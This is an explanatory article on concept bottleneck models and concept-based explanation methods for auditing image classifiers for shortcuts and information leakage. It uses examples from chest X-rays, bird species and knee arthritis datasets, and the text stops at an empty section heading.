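# Concept Bottlenecks and Concept-Based Explanation for Auditing Image Classifiers

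## What is a concept explanation, and what does an audit of an image classifier need from it?

Concept-based explanation methods explain an image classifier's output in terms of visual features people can name, such as "striped", "curved beak" or "irregular border". Some build the named features into the classifier before training, while others look for them inside an existing classifier. These methods are part of interpretability, the field that studies what machine learning models learn and why they behave as they do. They are commonly used for auditing, which means checking whether a classifier bases its answers on the features that should determine them.

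### Inside an image classifier

An image classifier takes an image and returns a score for each of several classes. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained a classifier to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays.

A computer represents an X-ray as a grid of numbers, one brightness value per pixel. The classifier is a neural network, a long series of layers that each turn the numbers they receive into new ones by simple arithmetic. Training adjusts the multipliers in that arithmetic until the network's output scores fit the labels. The numbers a layer produces for an image are its activations. Early layers tend to respond to edges and textures, and later ones to more complicated patterns. DeGrave and colleagues used a standard network design called DenseNet-121, which reduces an X-ray to 1,024 activations in its second-to-last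 layer. The last layer forms 15 weighted sums of these, one for COVID-19 and 14 for other chest conditions. Each sum is a logit, the raw score for a class. The formula 1/(1 + e^(−logit)) converts it to a probability, so a logit of 0 gives 50% and a logit of 2 gives 88%.

Many explanation methods also require the gradient, which is the change in a logit divided by the tiny increase in a pixel or activation that caused it. If raising a pixel by 0.01 raises the COVID-19 logit by 0.03, the gradient with respect to that pixel is about 3. The gradient describes only small changes, so blacking out a pixel whose gradient is near zero may still change the logit a good deal.

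### Shortcuts and test accuracy

DeGrave and colleagues built their first dataset much as the developers of several published COVID-19 classifiers had. The negative X-rays came from a repository of 112,120 images at one American hospital, and the positives came from a collection of 408 images gathered from journal figures and websites. Any feature that distinguished the two collections therefore predicted the label perfectly. One such feature was the style of the laterality marker, the small letter on an X-ray that shows which side of the body is which. A feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not what the label means is called a shortcut.

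To test whether the network used the markers, the researchers swapped them between one positive and one negative image. The negative image's log odds of COVID-19 (the logit, for this kind of output) rose by 13.85, which is enough to move a prediction from 0.1% to 99.9%. The positive image's log odds fell by 5.63. As a control, the researchers swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. Only four raised the negative image's score by more than the marker did, and none lowered the positive image's score by more.

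This did not show up in the network's test results. Test images usually come from the same source as the training images, and here they carried the same markers, so a network that relies on the markers can score as well as one that relies on the lungs. When DeGrave and colleagues tested their network on X-rays from a regional hospital system in Valencia, Spain, it lost half of its predictive performance.

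Birchfield (2026), in *Introduction to Computer Vision*, shows the same failure on a small scale. A small network learned to tell cats from automobiles using 300 photographs of each, and every automobile photograph had a white square, five pixels wide, in its top-left corner. The network scored 98.0% on test images with the square and 63.0% on images without it. A second network, trained without the square, scored 83.5% with it and 86.5% without it. Someone who had only the marked test set would have chosen the first network, even though it performed much worse on unmarked images.

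New data help only if they break the link between the shortcut and the label. In *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models*, Bender, Knopp and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to detect artery disease in images from two scanners of the same model, and varied how strongly the scanner correlated with the diagnosis. A classifier trained with a moderate correlation did well only when the test data had the same correlation or a stronger one. When the correlation in training was perfect, the predictions depended only on the scanner. Data from a new hospital can also contain the same shortcut. The COVID-19 network relied partly on how patients were positioned, which also differed between positive and negative cases in the Spanish data. DeGrave and colleagues concluded that only a minority of the network's performance came from real signs of disease.

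### What a heatmap shows

Developers who suspect a shortcut often start with a heatmap, an overlay that marks the parts of an image that most influence the output. The simplest kind, a saliency map, colours each pixel by the size of its gradient. Grad-CAM, a popular alternative, uses the activations of a late layer, which form a stack of coarse grids. It weights each grid by the average gradient over that grid, sums the weighted grids and keeps the positive part.

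Heatmaps catch some shortcuts. The X-ray heatmaps highlighted the laterality markers, which prompted the swap. In Birchfield's experiment, saliency maps were brightest inside the white square on 96% of marked images, and Grad-CAM maps on 100%. But both shortcuts were compact and visible, and Birchfield knew where to look.

A heatmap shows which part of an image influenced a classifier's output, but not which feature of that part mattered. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022) gives an example from bird species classification. The maps usually highlight the head or upper body whatever the species, so they look almost identical, and a viewer can only guess whether the classifier relied on colour, texture or the shape of a body part. Heat over a laterality marker (the L or R on an X-ray) is ambiguous in the same way, since the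 network could be responding to the letter's style, brightness or position.

The location a heatmap highlights can also mislead. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes a network that had learned to rely on a planted red patch and then misclassified a sheep without the patch as a cow. Because the patch was absent, Grad-CAM highlighted the sheep. In Birchfield's test on unmarked images, by contrast, Grad-CAM still peaked in the corner 92% of the time, but the corner was now empty, so a viewer who had not heard about the white square would have had nothing to recognise. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) notes that shortcuts linked to demographic groups can be diffuse and hard to tie to any consistent region.

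Viewers can misread the maps as well. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) trained networks on pictures with captions printed in them. They then tested each network with the captions removed to find out whether it relied more on the picture or the caption. When 50 online workers tried to judge this from saliency maps, they were right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and they were very confident about as often when wrong as when right. The study covered two kinds of saliency map and did not include Grad-CAM.

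### Concepts

*CRAFT* (2022), which introduced a method for finding concepts automatically, criticised heatmaps for showing where in an image the features that influence a classifier are, but not what those features are. Concepts, which are visual features that a person can name and recognise, are meant to supply that missing information.

Definitions of a concept vary. *Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision* (2024) defaults to any notion that natural language can describe, but also quotes a stricter definition, under which a feature counts as a concept only if it is important to the model's decision. The stricter definition doesn't suit an audit, because the auditor starts with a name, such as "laterality marker", and doesn't yet know whether the network uses it. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) count any distinct, reusable unit of information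 as a concept, whether or not people have a word for it. Nameable features suit an audit better because a person has to read the result, but a network may depend on features that natural language can't describe.

A concept's name also has to become something a computer can measure. People can label the training images with it, collect a few dozen pictures that show it, or describe it in text. The text option uses a vision-language model such as CLIP, which has one encoder for images and another for text. Both encoders place their output in the same space, so a photograph can be compared with a sentence describing it. Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) explain in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* that averaging the positions of several captions that mention a concept gives a direction for it without any labelled images.

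Four families of methods work with concepts or something close to them. Concept bottleneck models first predict a score for each named concept, then predict the class from those scores. Methods for testing concepts after training, such as TCAV, measure whether a network's logit for a class responds to a concept the user chooses. Discovery methods, such as CRAFT and sparse autoencoders, search the activations for recurring patterns, which a person or another model then names. Mechanistic methods trace how internal parts of the network interact to produce the output, and those parts may or may not match a named concept.

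### What an auditor asks

For the X-ray network, an auditor would want to know three things:

1. Is the concept encoded, in the sense that the activations carry information about it?
2. Does the output depend on it?
3. Does the output depend on anything that the list of concepts omits?

A network can encode a concept without its output depending on that concept, though the two are easy to confuse. The usual check for encoding is a probe, a small classifier that learns to predict the concept from the activations. Su and Zhang (2026) show in *Encoding, Decodability, and Use* why a successful probe does not settle whether the network uses the concept. Suppose the activations are two unrelated numbers, M and Z, and the network outputs the sign of Z. A probe can recover M perfectly, but changing M never changes the output.

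A failed probe also doesn't prove that the activations lack information about what it was trying to predict. Suppose M varies symmetrically around zero and the only activation is M². The activation gives the size of M but not its sign, so the guess that minimizes squared error is always zero, and the probe does no better than it would without the activation.

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found both kinds of mismatch in a vision transformer they had trained to count black shapes. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and keeps a set of activations for each patch, plus a summary set from which it makes its prediction. By the middle layers, a probe could read the count from the summary activations with over 90% accuracy. Yet replacing those activations with ones from an image with a different count changed the prediction only when the replacement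 was made in the final layers. Probes recovered the count poorly from the middle-layer activations of patches that contained shapes, but transplanting those activations flipped the prediction. The study tested one network on synthetic images, so it shows that these mismatches occur but gives little idea how common they are.

Showing that a classifier depends on a concept therefore requires an intervention, in which the auditor changes the concept, holds everything else fixed and checks whether the output changes. Swapping the laterality markers came close to this. Few concepts can be removed from an image as cleanly as a printed letter, which is one reason researchers often intervene on the activations instead.

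Omission is the hardest of the three to check. If an auditor tested the X-ray network against the lung findings that a radiologist would list, every result might be correct while the marker still drove the predictions. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) lists shortcuts that researchers have found in medical classifiers, including scanner type, chest drains and surgical skin markings. None of these is a sign of the disease in question, but an auditor could at least think of them. The same paper points out that networks can also tell a person's sex from a brain scan, although clinicians generally cannot identify the features that would let them do so reliably. In the scanner study, Bender and colleagues cleaned the known device artefacts out of their images, but a network could still tell the two machines apart almost perfectly from a patch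 three millimetres across, using a residue that nobody would have put on a list of concepts.

### Four grounds for a claim

How far an auditor can trust a claim about a model depends on what supports it, and some claims follow from how the model is built. The last stage of a concept bottleneck model receives only the concept scores, so anything that affects the predicted class must pass through them. This holds for every image and needs no experiment, but it doesn't determine what information the scores contain. Knab, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) point out in *What's in the Bottle?* that when the concepts don't cover what the task requires, the missing information is either lost, which lowers accuracy, or leaks through the scores anyway.

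TCAV uses a statistical test to guard against chance results. Kim and colleagues observed that even a random set of pictures produces a direction in the activations, for which TCAV would return a number. They therefore repeat the measurement, typically 500 times with different random comparison images, and discard concepts whose results are inconsistent. A concept that passes has a stable relationship to the class, but the direction could still represent something that merely tends to accompany the concept.

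Canizales and colleagues aim for a stronger guarantee, based on logical proof. They look for the smallest sets of concepts that are enough to preserve a prediction when every other concept on the list is erased from the activations. Checking every combination is impractical for a long list, since 20 concepts already give about a million. They avoid this by assuming that restoring an erased concept never moves the network away from its original prediction, an assumption they support with experiments. The guarantee depends on that assumption and covers only the concepts on the list.

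The remaining kind of evidence comes from experiments on the network's internals, such as Huang and Chang's transplants, or ablation, which removes or overwrites an internal part to see how the output changes. These experiments give direct evidence of cause and effect for the parts and images tested. Barez and colleagues call a method mechanistic only if it intervenes in this way. They also warn that an experiment can find one pathway behind a behaviour and miss others, so an auditor who has shown that the X-ray network uses the lungs has not yet ruled out that it also uses the marker.

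## How does a concept bottleneck model work?

As early as 2009, researchers built classifiers for face recognition and animal identification that relied on named concepts, but ordinary neural networks soon became more accurate. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) revived the idea with a simple way to turn a modern image classifier into a bottleneck model. The survey by Knab and colleagues covers two papers on such models from 2020 and 50 from 2025.

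### The two predictors

The concept predictor, g, is usually a large neural network. It turns an image x into k concept scores, one for each concept on the list. The label predictor, f, is usually much smaller and turns the scores into a class. The predicted class ŷ is therefore

ŷ = f(g(x))

Koh and colleagues turn an ordinary classifier into a concept bottleneck model by resizing one of its layers to k neurons, one for each concept, and adding a penalty during training whenever a neuron's output differs from the label for its concept. Only the training images need labels, one for the class and one for each concept.

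All the information f uses must pass through the concept scores. Whether the model can be accurate depends on an assumption that Knab and colleagues write as y ⊥ x | c, meaning that once the true concepts c are known, the image x holds no further information about the class y. The assumption fails if, for example, two species differ only in leg colour and the concept list omits it. The model can then tell them apart only through leakage, where the scores for other concepts also encode leg colour.

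The assumption doesn't require concepts to cause the class. Koh and colleagues give the example of a knee that is swollen because of arthritis. The swelling doesn't cause the arthritis, but a model can still use it as evidence. Changing the swelling score shows how the model's prediction would change, but not what would happen to the patient if the swelling went down.

### Three ways to train it

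Training uses two measures of error. The concept loss, L_C, is large when the concept scores differ from the concept labels, and the label loss, L_Y, is large when the predicted class is wrong. Koh and colleagues compared three ways of combining these losses, summing each over the training images.

Independent training fits the two predictors separately. The concept predictor g minimises Σ L_C(g(x), c), and the label predictor f minimises Σ L_Y(f(c), y). f learns from perfect concept labels, but in use it receives the imperfect scores that g produces.

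Sequential training fits g in the same way, freezes it, and then trains f on g's actual output by minimising Σ L_Y(f(g(x)), y). If g often labels shadows as streaks, f can learn to give streaks less weight.

Joint training fits both at once by minimising

Σ [L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λ L_C(g(x), c)]

The number λ sets how much concept accuracy counts. As λ approaches zero, the model becomes an ordinary classifier with a narrow layer in the middle. As λ grows, the result approaches sequential training.

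Only joint training lets the label loss change the concept predictor. At each step, the training algorithm computes how a small change in each concept score would affect the label loss, and adjusts g accordingly. This often makes the concept scores more accurate too, since detecting streaks reliably helps to tell streaked species from plain ones. But if a score of 0.6 for "streaked breast" gives a better class prediction than the correct score of 0, the label loss moves the score towards 0.6, and only the concept loss counteracts this. An auditor therefore needs to know how a bottleneck model was trained as well as its architecture, because after joint training with a small λ, the scores may no longer measure the concepts they are named after.

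### A worked example

A toy model tells chipping sparrows from song sparrows using three concepts. Its label predictor is linear, so each species' logit is a weighted sum of the concept scores. The weights and scores here are invented.

| Concept | Score for this photo | Weight for chipping sparrow | Weight for song sparrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddish-brown crown | 0.9 | 2 | −1 |
| Streaked breast | 0.8 | −3 | 3 |
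| Black line through the eye | 0.6 | 1 | −1 |

The photo shows a chipping sparrow, which has a plain breast, but twigs cast stripes of shadow across it and the concept predictor gives "streaked breast" a score of 0.8. The logits are:

- Chipping sparrow: 2 × 0.9 − 3 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.6 = 0.0
- Song sparrow: −1 × 0.9 + 3 × 0.8 − 1 × 0.6 = 0.9

With two classes, the difference between the logits determines the probabilities. The song sparrow logit is 0.9 higher, so the model gives song sparrow a probability of 71% and misclassifies the bird.

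A birdwatcher who notices the mistake can set "streaked breast" to 0 and recompute the class. This is called an intervention, and it requires no retraining. The chipping sparrow's logit rises to 2.4 and the song sparrow's falls to −1.5, so the model now gives chipping sparrow a probability of 98%. Correcting a different concept may not change the prediction. If the birdwatcher had instead corrected the eye line from 0.6 to 1, the logits would have been 0.4 for chipping sparrow and 0.5 for song sparrow, and the model would still have predicted song sparrow.

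The arithmetic also explains the prediction. Streaks added 4.8 to the song sparrow's lead, while the crown and eye line together subtracted 3.9. An auditor can see that the label predictor's weight on streaks was sensible and that the error was in detecting them.

This gets harder as the model grows. A linear label predictor with 112 concepts and 200 species has 22,400 weights. Bénard, Arfib and colleagues (2026), in *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images*, cite a model that used about 50 concepts for each of only ten classes, when the recommended number is around five. They replace the weighted sum with a sum of curves, usually one per concept, which lets a score's effect level off or rise steeply but can still be plotted. Even a single score can be ambiguous. Knab and colleagues point out that a score near zero may mean that the evidence for a concept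 is weak, that the concept is definitely absent, or that its status is unknown. If a sparrow is facing away from the camera, a low score for "streaked breast" doesn't show that its breast is plain.

### The bird and knee experiments

Koh and colleagues tested their models on CUB (Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011), which is now the standard dataset for this research. It contains 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. Crowdworkers, who were not bird experts, marked each photograph for 312 yes-or-no attributes such as wing colour and beak shape. The workers often disagreed, so Koh and colleagues took a majority vote within each species. For example, if more than half of the crow photographs had the label "black wings", every crow photograph got it. They then kept the 112 attributes that at least ten species had. Every training photograph of a species therefore has the same concept labels, even if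 the bird is a juvenile or its wings are out of view.

Their second dataset contained 36,369 knee observations from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a long-running study of people with or at risk of arthritis. The models predicted a severity grade from 0 to 3 using ten concepts that radiologists had graded, including bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. The knee results below are root mean square errors, which measure the typical distance from the correct grade, so lower is better.

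| Training | Bird species accuracy | Bird concept accuracy | Knee grade error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 76.0% | 96.6% | 0.435 |
| Sequential | 75.7% | 96.6% | 0.418 |
| Joint | 80.1% | 96.9% | 0.418 |
| Standard network, no concepts | 82.5% | – | 0.441 |

The networks were small by current standards, so these figures are mainly useful for comparing training schemes. On the knee task, the bottleneck did not hurt performance, and sequential training matched the standard network with about a quarter of the data. On the bird task, the bottleneck lowered accuracy by two to seven percentage points. The concept accuracies are less impressive than they look, because only about one bird concept label in ten is positive, so a model that always answered "no" would be right about 90% of the time. Even at 96.9% accuracy, a model gets three or four concepts wrong per photograph.

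To simulate interventions, Koh and colleagues replaced predicted concepts with the dataset's own labels. Correcting two concepts cut the knee error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. Independent training gave the best results once all ten concepts were corrected, which makes sense because its label predictor had learned from true concept labels. A joint model with λ set to 0.01 instead of 1 did slightly worse when it received the correct concepts, because its label predictor had adapted to concept scores that no longer matched the concepts they were named after.

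Correcting bird concepts was more awkward because g passes on concept logits in the sequential and joint bird models, and no particular logit means "yes". Koh and colleagues used the 95th percentile of each concept's training logits for "yes" and the 5th for "no". They also corrected related concepts together, so one answer about wing colour set every wing-colour attribute. Accuracy rose substantially, but only after they had corrected several groups of concepts. A joint model that passed on probabilities responded better to corrections, though its accuracy without them was lower, at 77.6%. All of these results assume an expert who never makes a mistake, which is why Koh and colleagues called the bird results optimistic.

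Another experiment tested how much the models relied on backgrounds. The researchers cut the birds out of their photographs and pasted each species onto its own kind of background for training, then shuffled the backgrounds for the test. The standard network was 37.3% accurate, while the bottleneck models were 50.4% to 51.8% accurate. Several species share each concept, so a concept such as "black wings" appeared against several backgrounds in training and was less strongly correlated with any one of them. The bottleneck reduced the reliance on backgrounds but probably didn't remove it. The bottleneck models got about 7% of concepts wrong, roughly twice the rate on ordinary photographs, although pasted birds may also be harder to recognise. Backgrounds can affect the concept scores, and an auditor can't tell from the scores when this happens.

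### Hard concepts and links between them

Koh and colleagues' sequential and joint bird models use soft concepts, which pass on graded scores. A hard bottleneck passes on only a yes or no for each concept, so less extra information can leak through. In *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022) set out to make hard models as accurate as soft ones.

Their hard model treats each concept score as a probability and draws a yes or no from it. In the sparrow example, "streaked breast" would be "yes" in 80% of draws. The model averages the class predictions over 200 sets of draws. The draws are independent, which causes problems when concepts depend on one another. Suppose a bird's wing is either red or black, with a 50% probability of each. Independent draws would give the bird both colours a quarter of the time and neither colour another quarter.

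An autoregressive bottleneck avoids this by predicting the concepts one after another, using the image and its earlier predictions. Once it has sampled "black wing", it can lower the probability of "red wing". On CUB, this raised the share of test images with all 112 concepts correct from 68.0% to 81.4%, and species accuracy from 79.5% to 81.7%. The most accurate soft model in the comparison reached 82.7% on species but got every concept right on only 47.9% of images.

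Corrections need an extra step because a user may correct a concept late in the sequence that is related to an earlier one. The model gives more weight to sets of draws in which the corrected value was likely. If a user confirms a red wing, the model gives little weight to sets with an earlier draw of black.

An auditor of a hard model can read a definite yes or no for each concept in each draw, and can enter any combination of answers to see which species the model predicts. But Havasi and colleagues used a small neural network as the label predictor on CUB, so the auditor has no simple table of weights to inspect. The links between concepts are also spread across separate small networks, one for each concept. In *CBM-Bench*, Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues (2026) compared several bottleneck designs on CUB and two other datasets and found that hard models often lost class accuracy and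 were difficult to train, though soft ones leaked more.

Vandenhirtz, Laguna and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, represent the links more directly. Their concept predictor outputs a mean for each concept's logit and a covariance for each pair, which measures how far the two tend to rise and fall together. It then draws hard concepts from this joint distribution. When a user corrects concept i, the mean logit of every other concept j shifts by

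(covariance of i and j ÷ variance of i) × (change in the logit of i)

Suppose a model misses that a yellow warbler in a photograph is mainly yellow, and a user corrects it. Suppose also that the logit for "mainly yellow" has a variance of 4 and a covariance of 3 with the logit for "yellow crown". If the correction raises the "mainly yellow" logit by 3, the "yellow crown" logit rises by 3 × 3/4 = 2.25. If the "yellow crown" logit started at −0.5, the probability of a yellow crown goes from about 38% to 85%, although the user corrected only "mainly yellow". *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) adds this ability to an already trained bottleneck model by training only the part that predicts covariances.

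In one version of the model, the covariances are the same for every image, and an auditor can read them as a single chart of which concepts the model links. The default version computes them separately for each image, which is more flexible but leaves no overall chart. In both versions, correcting one concept also changes others, so an auditor who wants to isolate the effect of the crown has to fix the remaining concepts as well. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) also models links between concepts, and its tests found no sign that this causes leakage.

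### Replacing scores with vectors

Concept embedding models widen the bottleneck. Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Embedding Models*, give each concept two vectors (lists of numbers), both computed from the image. One, c⁺, represents the concept as present and the other, c⁻, represents it as absent. The model also estimates a probability p that the concept is present and mixes the two vectors accordingly:

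p × c⁺ + (1 − p) × c⁻

The label predictor receives the mixed vectors for all the concepts. In one CUB experiment with 28 concepts and vectors of 16 numbers, it received 448 numbers instead of the 28 it would have received from an ordinary bottleneck. To correct a concept from p = 0.1 to "present", a user sets p to 1, which replaces a mixture of mostly c⁻ with c⁺ alone. During training, each concept is corrected in this way at random a quarter of the time, so that the label predictor learns to respond to corrections.

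The extra capacity helps most when the list of concepts is short. On a celebrity-face task with 256 classes and only six concepts, the embedding model was about five percentage points more accurate than a network with no concepts. It also responded well to corrections, and a few wrong ones harmed it less than they harmed ordinary bottleneck models.

That last result has a drawback for an auditor. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues suggest that a vector still carries information about the class even after a user has set its concept to the wrong value. They also plotted the vectors for "has white wings" and found one clear cluster for birds with white wings and another for birds without. Within each cluster, birds of the same species lay close together, so the vectors evidently held information about the species too. The researchers saw this as a richer representation of the concept. By contrast,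 *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) argues that embedding models may be less interpretable than ordinary bottleneck models because their vectors tend to increase leakage.

An auditor can still read the probability of each concept, but these probabilities don't determine the class. Two photographs can have the same 28 probabilities and be assigned different species, because their vectors differ. A successful correction is also weaker evidence, because setting "white wings" to 1 inserts a vector computed from that photograph, which can contain information about more than wing color. Corrections can also have less effect on images that differ from the training data. *V-CEM* (2025) found that the original embedding model responded less to corrections on such images than the paper's modified version did.

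### Side channels

A side channel lets some information about the image reach the label predictor without passing through the named concepts. It can make up for an incomplete list of concepts, but the model is no longer a strict bottleneck. Koh and colleagues warned that it also makes a single concept hard to isolate. If a user sets "black wings" to "no", the side channel may still indicate that the wings are black.

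Havasi and colleagues added a side channel of up to 100 unnamed yes-or-no variables to their hard model. A user can switch the channel off, and a small network then fills in the unnamed variables from the named concepts alone. When they trained the model on only some of CUB's concepts, corrections worked about as well as with the full list, except when very few concepts were included.

That doesn't show how much the model relies on the side channel. Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, note that a model can respond strongly to corrections and still get much of its information from outside the concepts. They measure reliance with the Sidechannel Independence Score, the share of images that get the same class whether the side channel is on or off. They also count the vectors in an embedding model as a side channel.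 An auditor can estimate the score from a test set of 1,000 images to within about four percentage points with 95% confidence, according to the formula they use (their example gives two points, which is too narrow).

Models that Debot and Marra trained only for accuracy had low scores, even on a task where the named concepts were enough to determine the answer. One reason is that some label predictors are too simple. For example, if the right answer is "yes" when exactly one of two concepts is present, no weighted sum of the two concepts can express that rule. A linear label predictor therefore needs the side channel even though the list of concepts is complete.

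Penalizing each disagreement between the two modes during training reduced the reliance. In a linear model that judged whether a celebrity looked young, the penalty lowered accuracy only from 84.94% to 84.75%. The model's largest weights then belonged to named concepts such as grey hair, whereas without the penalty many of them belonged to unnamed variables, and an auditor would have learned little from them.

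*Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) combines a side channel with the covariances of the stochastic model. When a user corrects a concept, the unnamed variables linked to it change too. This keeps the side channel from contradicting the correction, but part of the change in the predicted class may come through variables that the auditor can't name.

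## Can a prediction carry information that the concepts do not state?

Side channels and embedding vectors let extra information through by design. An ordinary bottleneck with one score per concept can also let it through, because a graded score can take many values even though the concept is either present or absent.

Suppose a model has to tell song sparrows from savannah sparrows, and "streaked breast" is its only concept. Both species have streaked breasts, so the correct concept label is "yes" for every bird and can't distinguish the species. But if the concept predictor gives every song sparrow a score of 0.9 and every savannah sparrow a score of 0.6, a label predictor with a cut-off at 0.75 classifies every bird correctly. Concept accuracy is also 100%, since both scores count as "yes". The difference between 0.6 and 0.9 might come from the yellow above a savannah sparrow's eye, or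 from the grass behind it, so an auditor who relies on the concept's name could wrongly conclude that the model uses streaks to tell the species apart. Leakage is information about the class that concept scores carry beyond what the named concepts describe.

### Leakage without joint training

Joint training is an obvious cause of leakage because it lets the label loss change the concept scores. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and Bhatt (2021) applied explanation methods such as saliency maps to bottleneck models and concluded that the concepts did not correspond to anything meaningful in the images. As a remedy, they suggested training the concept predictor without using the class labels.

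Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, showed that this is not enough. They trained a concept predictor on handwritten digits, excluding all 4s and 5s, to score two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", so the right answer was always "no". They then froze it and trained a label predictor to tell odd digits from even ones using only the two scores. The true concepts are useless for this task, so accuracy should have been 50%, but it was 69%.

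This happens because a concept score reflects how far an image is from the boundary between "yes" and "no", even when the answer is clearly "no". A digit that looks a little like a 4 gets a slightly higher score than one that looks nothing like a 4. The two scores therefore give each image a rough position among all the digits, and odd and even digits tend to have different positions. The concept predictor's training did not reward it for revealing the class.

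Leakage is worse when the concept list is incomplete. In another experiment, Mahinpei and colleagues used three unrelated yes-or-no concepts and a label that was "yes" when at least two of them were present, but left the third concept off the list. Given only the true values of the first two, no classifier can be right more than 75% of the time, because when exactly one of them is present the answer depends on the third. A jointly trained bottleneck was still almost perfect, because both of its scores also encoded part of the missing concept. Adding a third, unlabelled score didn't solve the problem, because it did not reliably encode the missing concept and sometimes encoded information about the other two.

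Hard bottlenecks can leak too. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless hard concepts, each defined by a random split of the space of possible images, revealed more about the images than one might expect. Enough arbitrary yes-or-no answers can distinguish one image from another. *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) also warns that irrelevant hard concepts can leak. An auditor of a hard model therefore still has to check whether each concept is relevant to the class.

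### Measuring leakage in bits

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2026), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, measure leakage with two quantities from information theory. The entropy of the class, H(y), is the uncertainty about the class before anyone has looked at the image:

H(y) = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is the probability of each class in turn. Two equally likely species give an entropy of 1 bit, and 200 give about 7.6 bits. The mutual information between a concept score ĉ and the class, I(ĉ; y), is the average number of bits by which knowing the score reduces that uncertainty:

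I(ĉ; y) = H(y) − H(y | ĉ)

The last term is the uncertainty that remains once the score is known. The concepts-task leakage score for concept i is the information that its score carries about the class, minus the information that the true concept carries, as a share of the total uncertainty:

CTL = max(0, [I(ĉᵢ; y) − I(cᵢ; y)] / H(y))

In the sparrow example, H(y) is 1 bit. The true concept is the same for both species, so it carries 0 bits, while the score identifies the species, so it carries 1 bit. Leakage is therefore (1 − 0)/1 = 1, the maximum. With four equally likely species, two with streaks and two without, H(y) is 2 bits and the true concept supplies 1 of them. If each species gets its own score, the score supplies both bits, and leakage is (2 − 1)/2 = 0.5. When the difference is negative, the model has learned the concept poorly, and the formula returns zero. A model's overall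 leakage is the average over its concepts.

A companion measure covers interconcept leakage, where the score for one concept carries information about another. It compares the scores with the true concepts in the same way:

ICL = max(0, I(ĉᵢ; ĉⱼ)/√(H(ĉᵢ)H(ĉⱼ)) − I(cᵢ; cⱼ)/√(H(cᵢ)H(cⱼ)))

If crown colour and breast streaks are unrelated among real birds but the crown score rises whenever the breast is streaked, ICL is above zero. This redundancy can help a model, because the crown score can make up for a mistake about streaks. But a user who corrects the crown score also erases some information about the breast.

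### Leakage and corrections

Parisini and colleagues tested whether the measures predict how models respond to corrections. They trained a label predictor on the true concepts and recorded its accuracy. Then they replaced all of a bottleneck model's scores with the true concepts and recorded how far its accuracy fell below the first predictor's. A shortfall means that the model's own label predictor had learned to depend on something in the scores other than the concepts.

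Two of their models, trained on images of geometric shapes, had 100% concept accuracy and 100% class accuracy, to three decimal places. The corrections changed the exact values of the scores but almost no answers. The models differed only in λ, the weight on concept accuracy in joint training. The model with λ = 0.1 showed no shortfall, while the model with λ = 0.01 fell short by 67 percentage points and scored higher on both leakage measures.

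Across eight datasets, the correlation between CTL and the shortfall ranged from 0.49 to 0.84. It was 0.72 on the CUB bird photographs and lowest on images of skin lesions, where CTL accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in shortfall between models. ICL's correlation was usually slightly weaker, and an older measure called the Oracle Impurity Score had no correlation with the shortfall on the skin lesions. So a high CTL is a good reason to distrust corrections, but it can't be used to predict the shortfall precisely. Successful corrections also don't prove that a model is free of leakage.

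CTL also looks at one concept at a time and compares only amounts of information. In the example with four species, suppose the score ignored streaks and separated the birds by leg colour, which also splits them two and two. The score and the true concept would each carry 1 bit, so the measured leakage would be zero even though the score had nothing to do with streaks. Checking concept accuracy would expose this particular model. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) instead estimates I(y; ĉ | c), the information that all the scores together add for someone who already knows the true concepts. This would be 1 bit in the leg-colour case. The paper tests the measure mainly on synthetic data, and some estimates fell below zero, which is impossible for a true amount of information and shows how hard these quantities are to estimate.

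A simpler test shuffles the concept labels before training, so the concepts no longer mean anything. Any accuracy above chance must then come from leakage. In *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models*, hard bottlenecks stayed at or near chance on this test. A label-free bottleneck, which doesn't need people to label the concepts, was almost as accurate as with the true labels.

### Four causes

Parisini and colleagues trace leakage to four design choices, including a low λ and a form of score that can hold more information than the concept needs. Raising λ reduced leakage in their models, though never to zero, and very high values sometimes made training fail or brought the leakage back. Logits leaked more than probabilities, and the vectors in concept embedding models can hold even more information. Embedding models trained on CUB were about as accurate as before with up to 90% of the concepts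 removed, so they can't have been relying mainly on the concepts.

A third cause is an incomplete concept list, with which leakage was higher in 14 of 15 comparisons. The last is a label predictor too simple for the task, which increased leakage in seven of nine comparisons. If the correct rule isn't a weighted sum of the concepts, a linear label predictor can still succeed when the concept predictor computes part of the rule and encodes the result in the concept scores. This is a problem for auditors because a linear label predictor has weights that are easy to read, but the scores they multiply may no longer mean what their names suggest.

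Parisini and colleagues also found a kind of leakage that can make corrections look better than they are. Embedding models are trained with corrections, so they can learn to store more information about the class in the vector for the right answer than in the vector for the wrong one. Correcting a concept then gives the model some of that information. They found this on CUB and one synthetic dataset, but not on the other three datasets they tested.

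### A penalty for extra information

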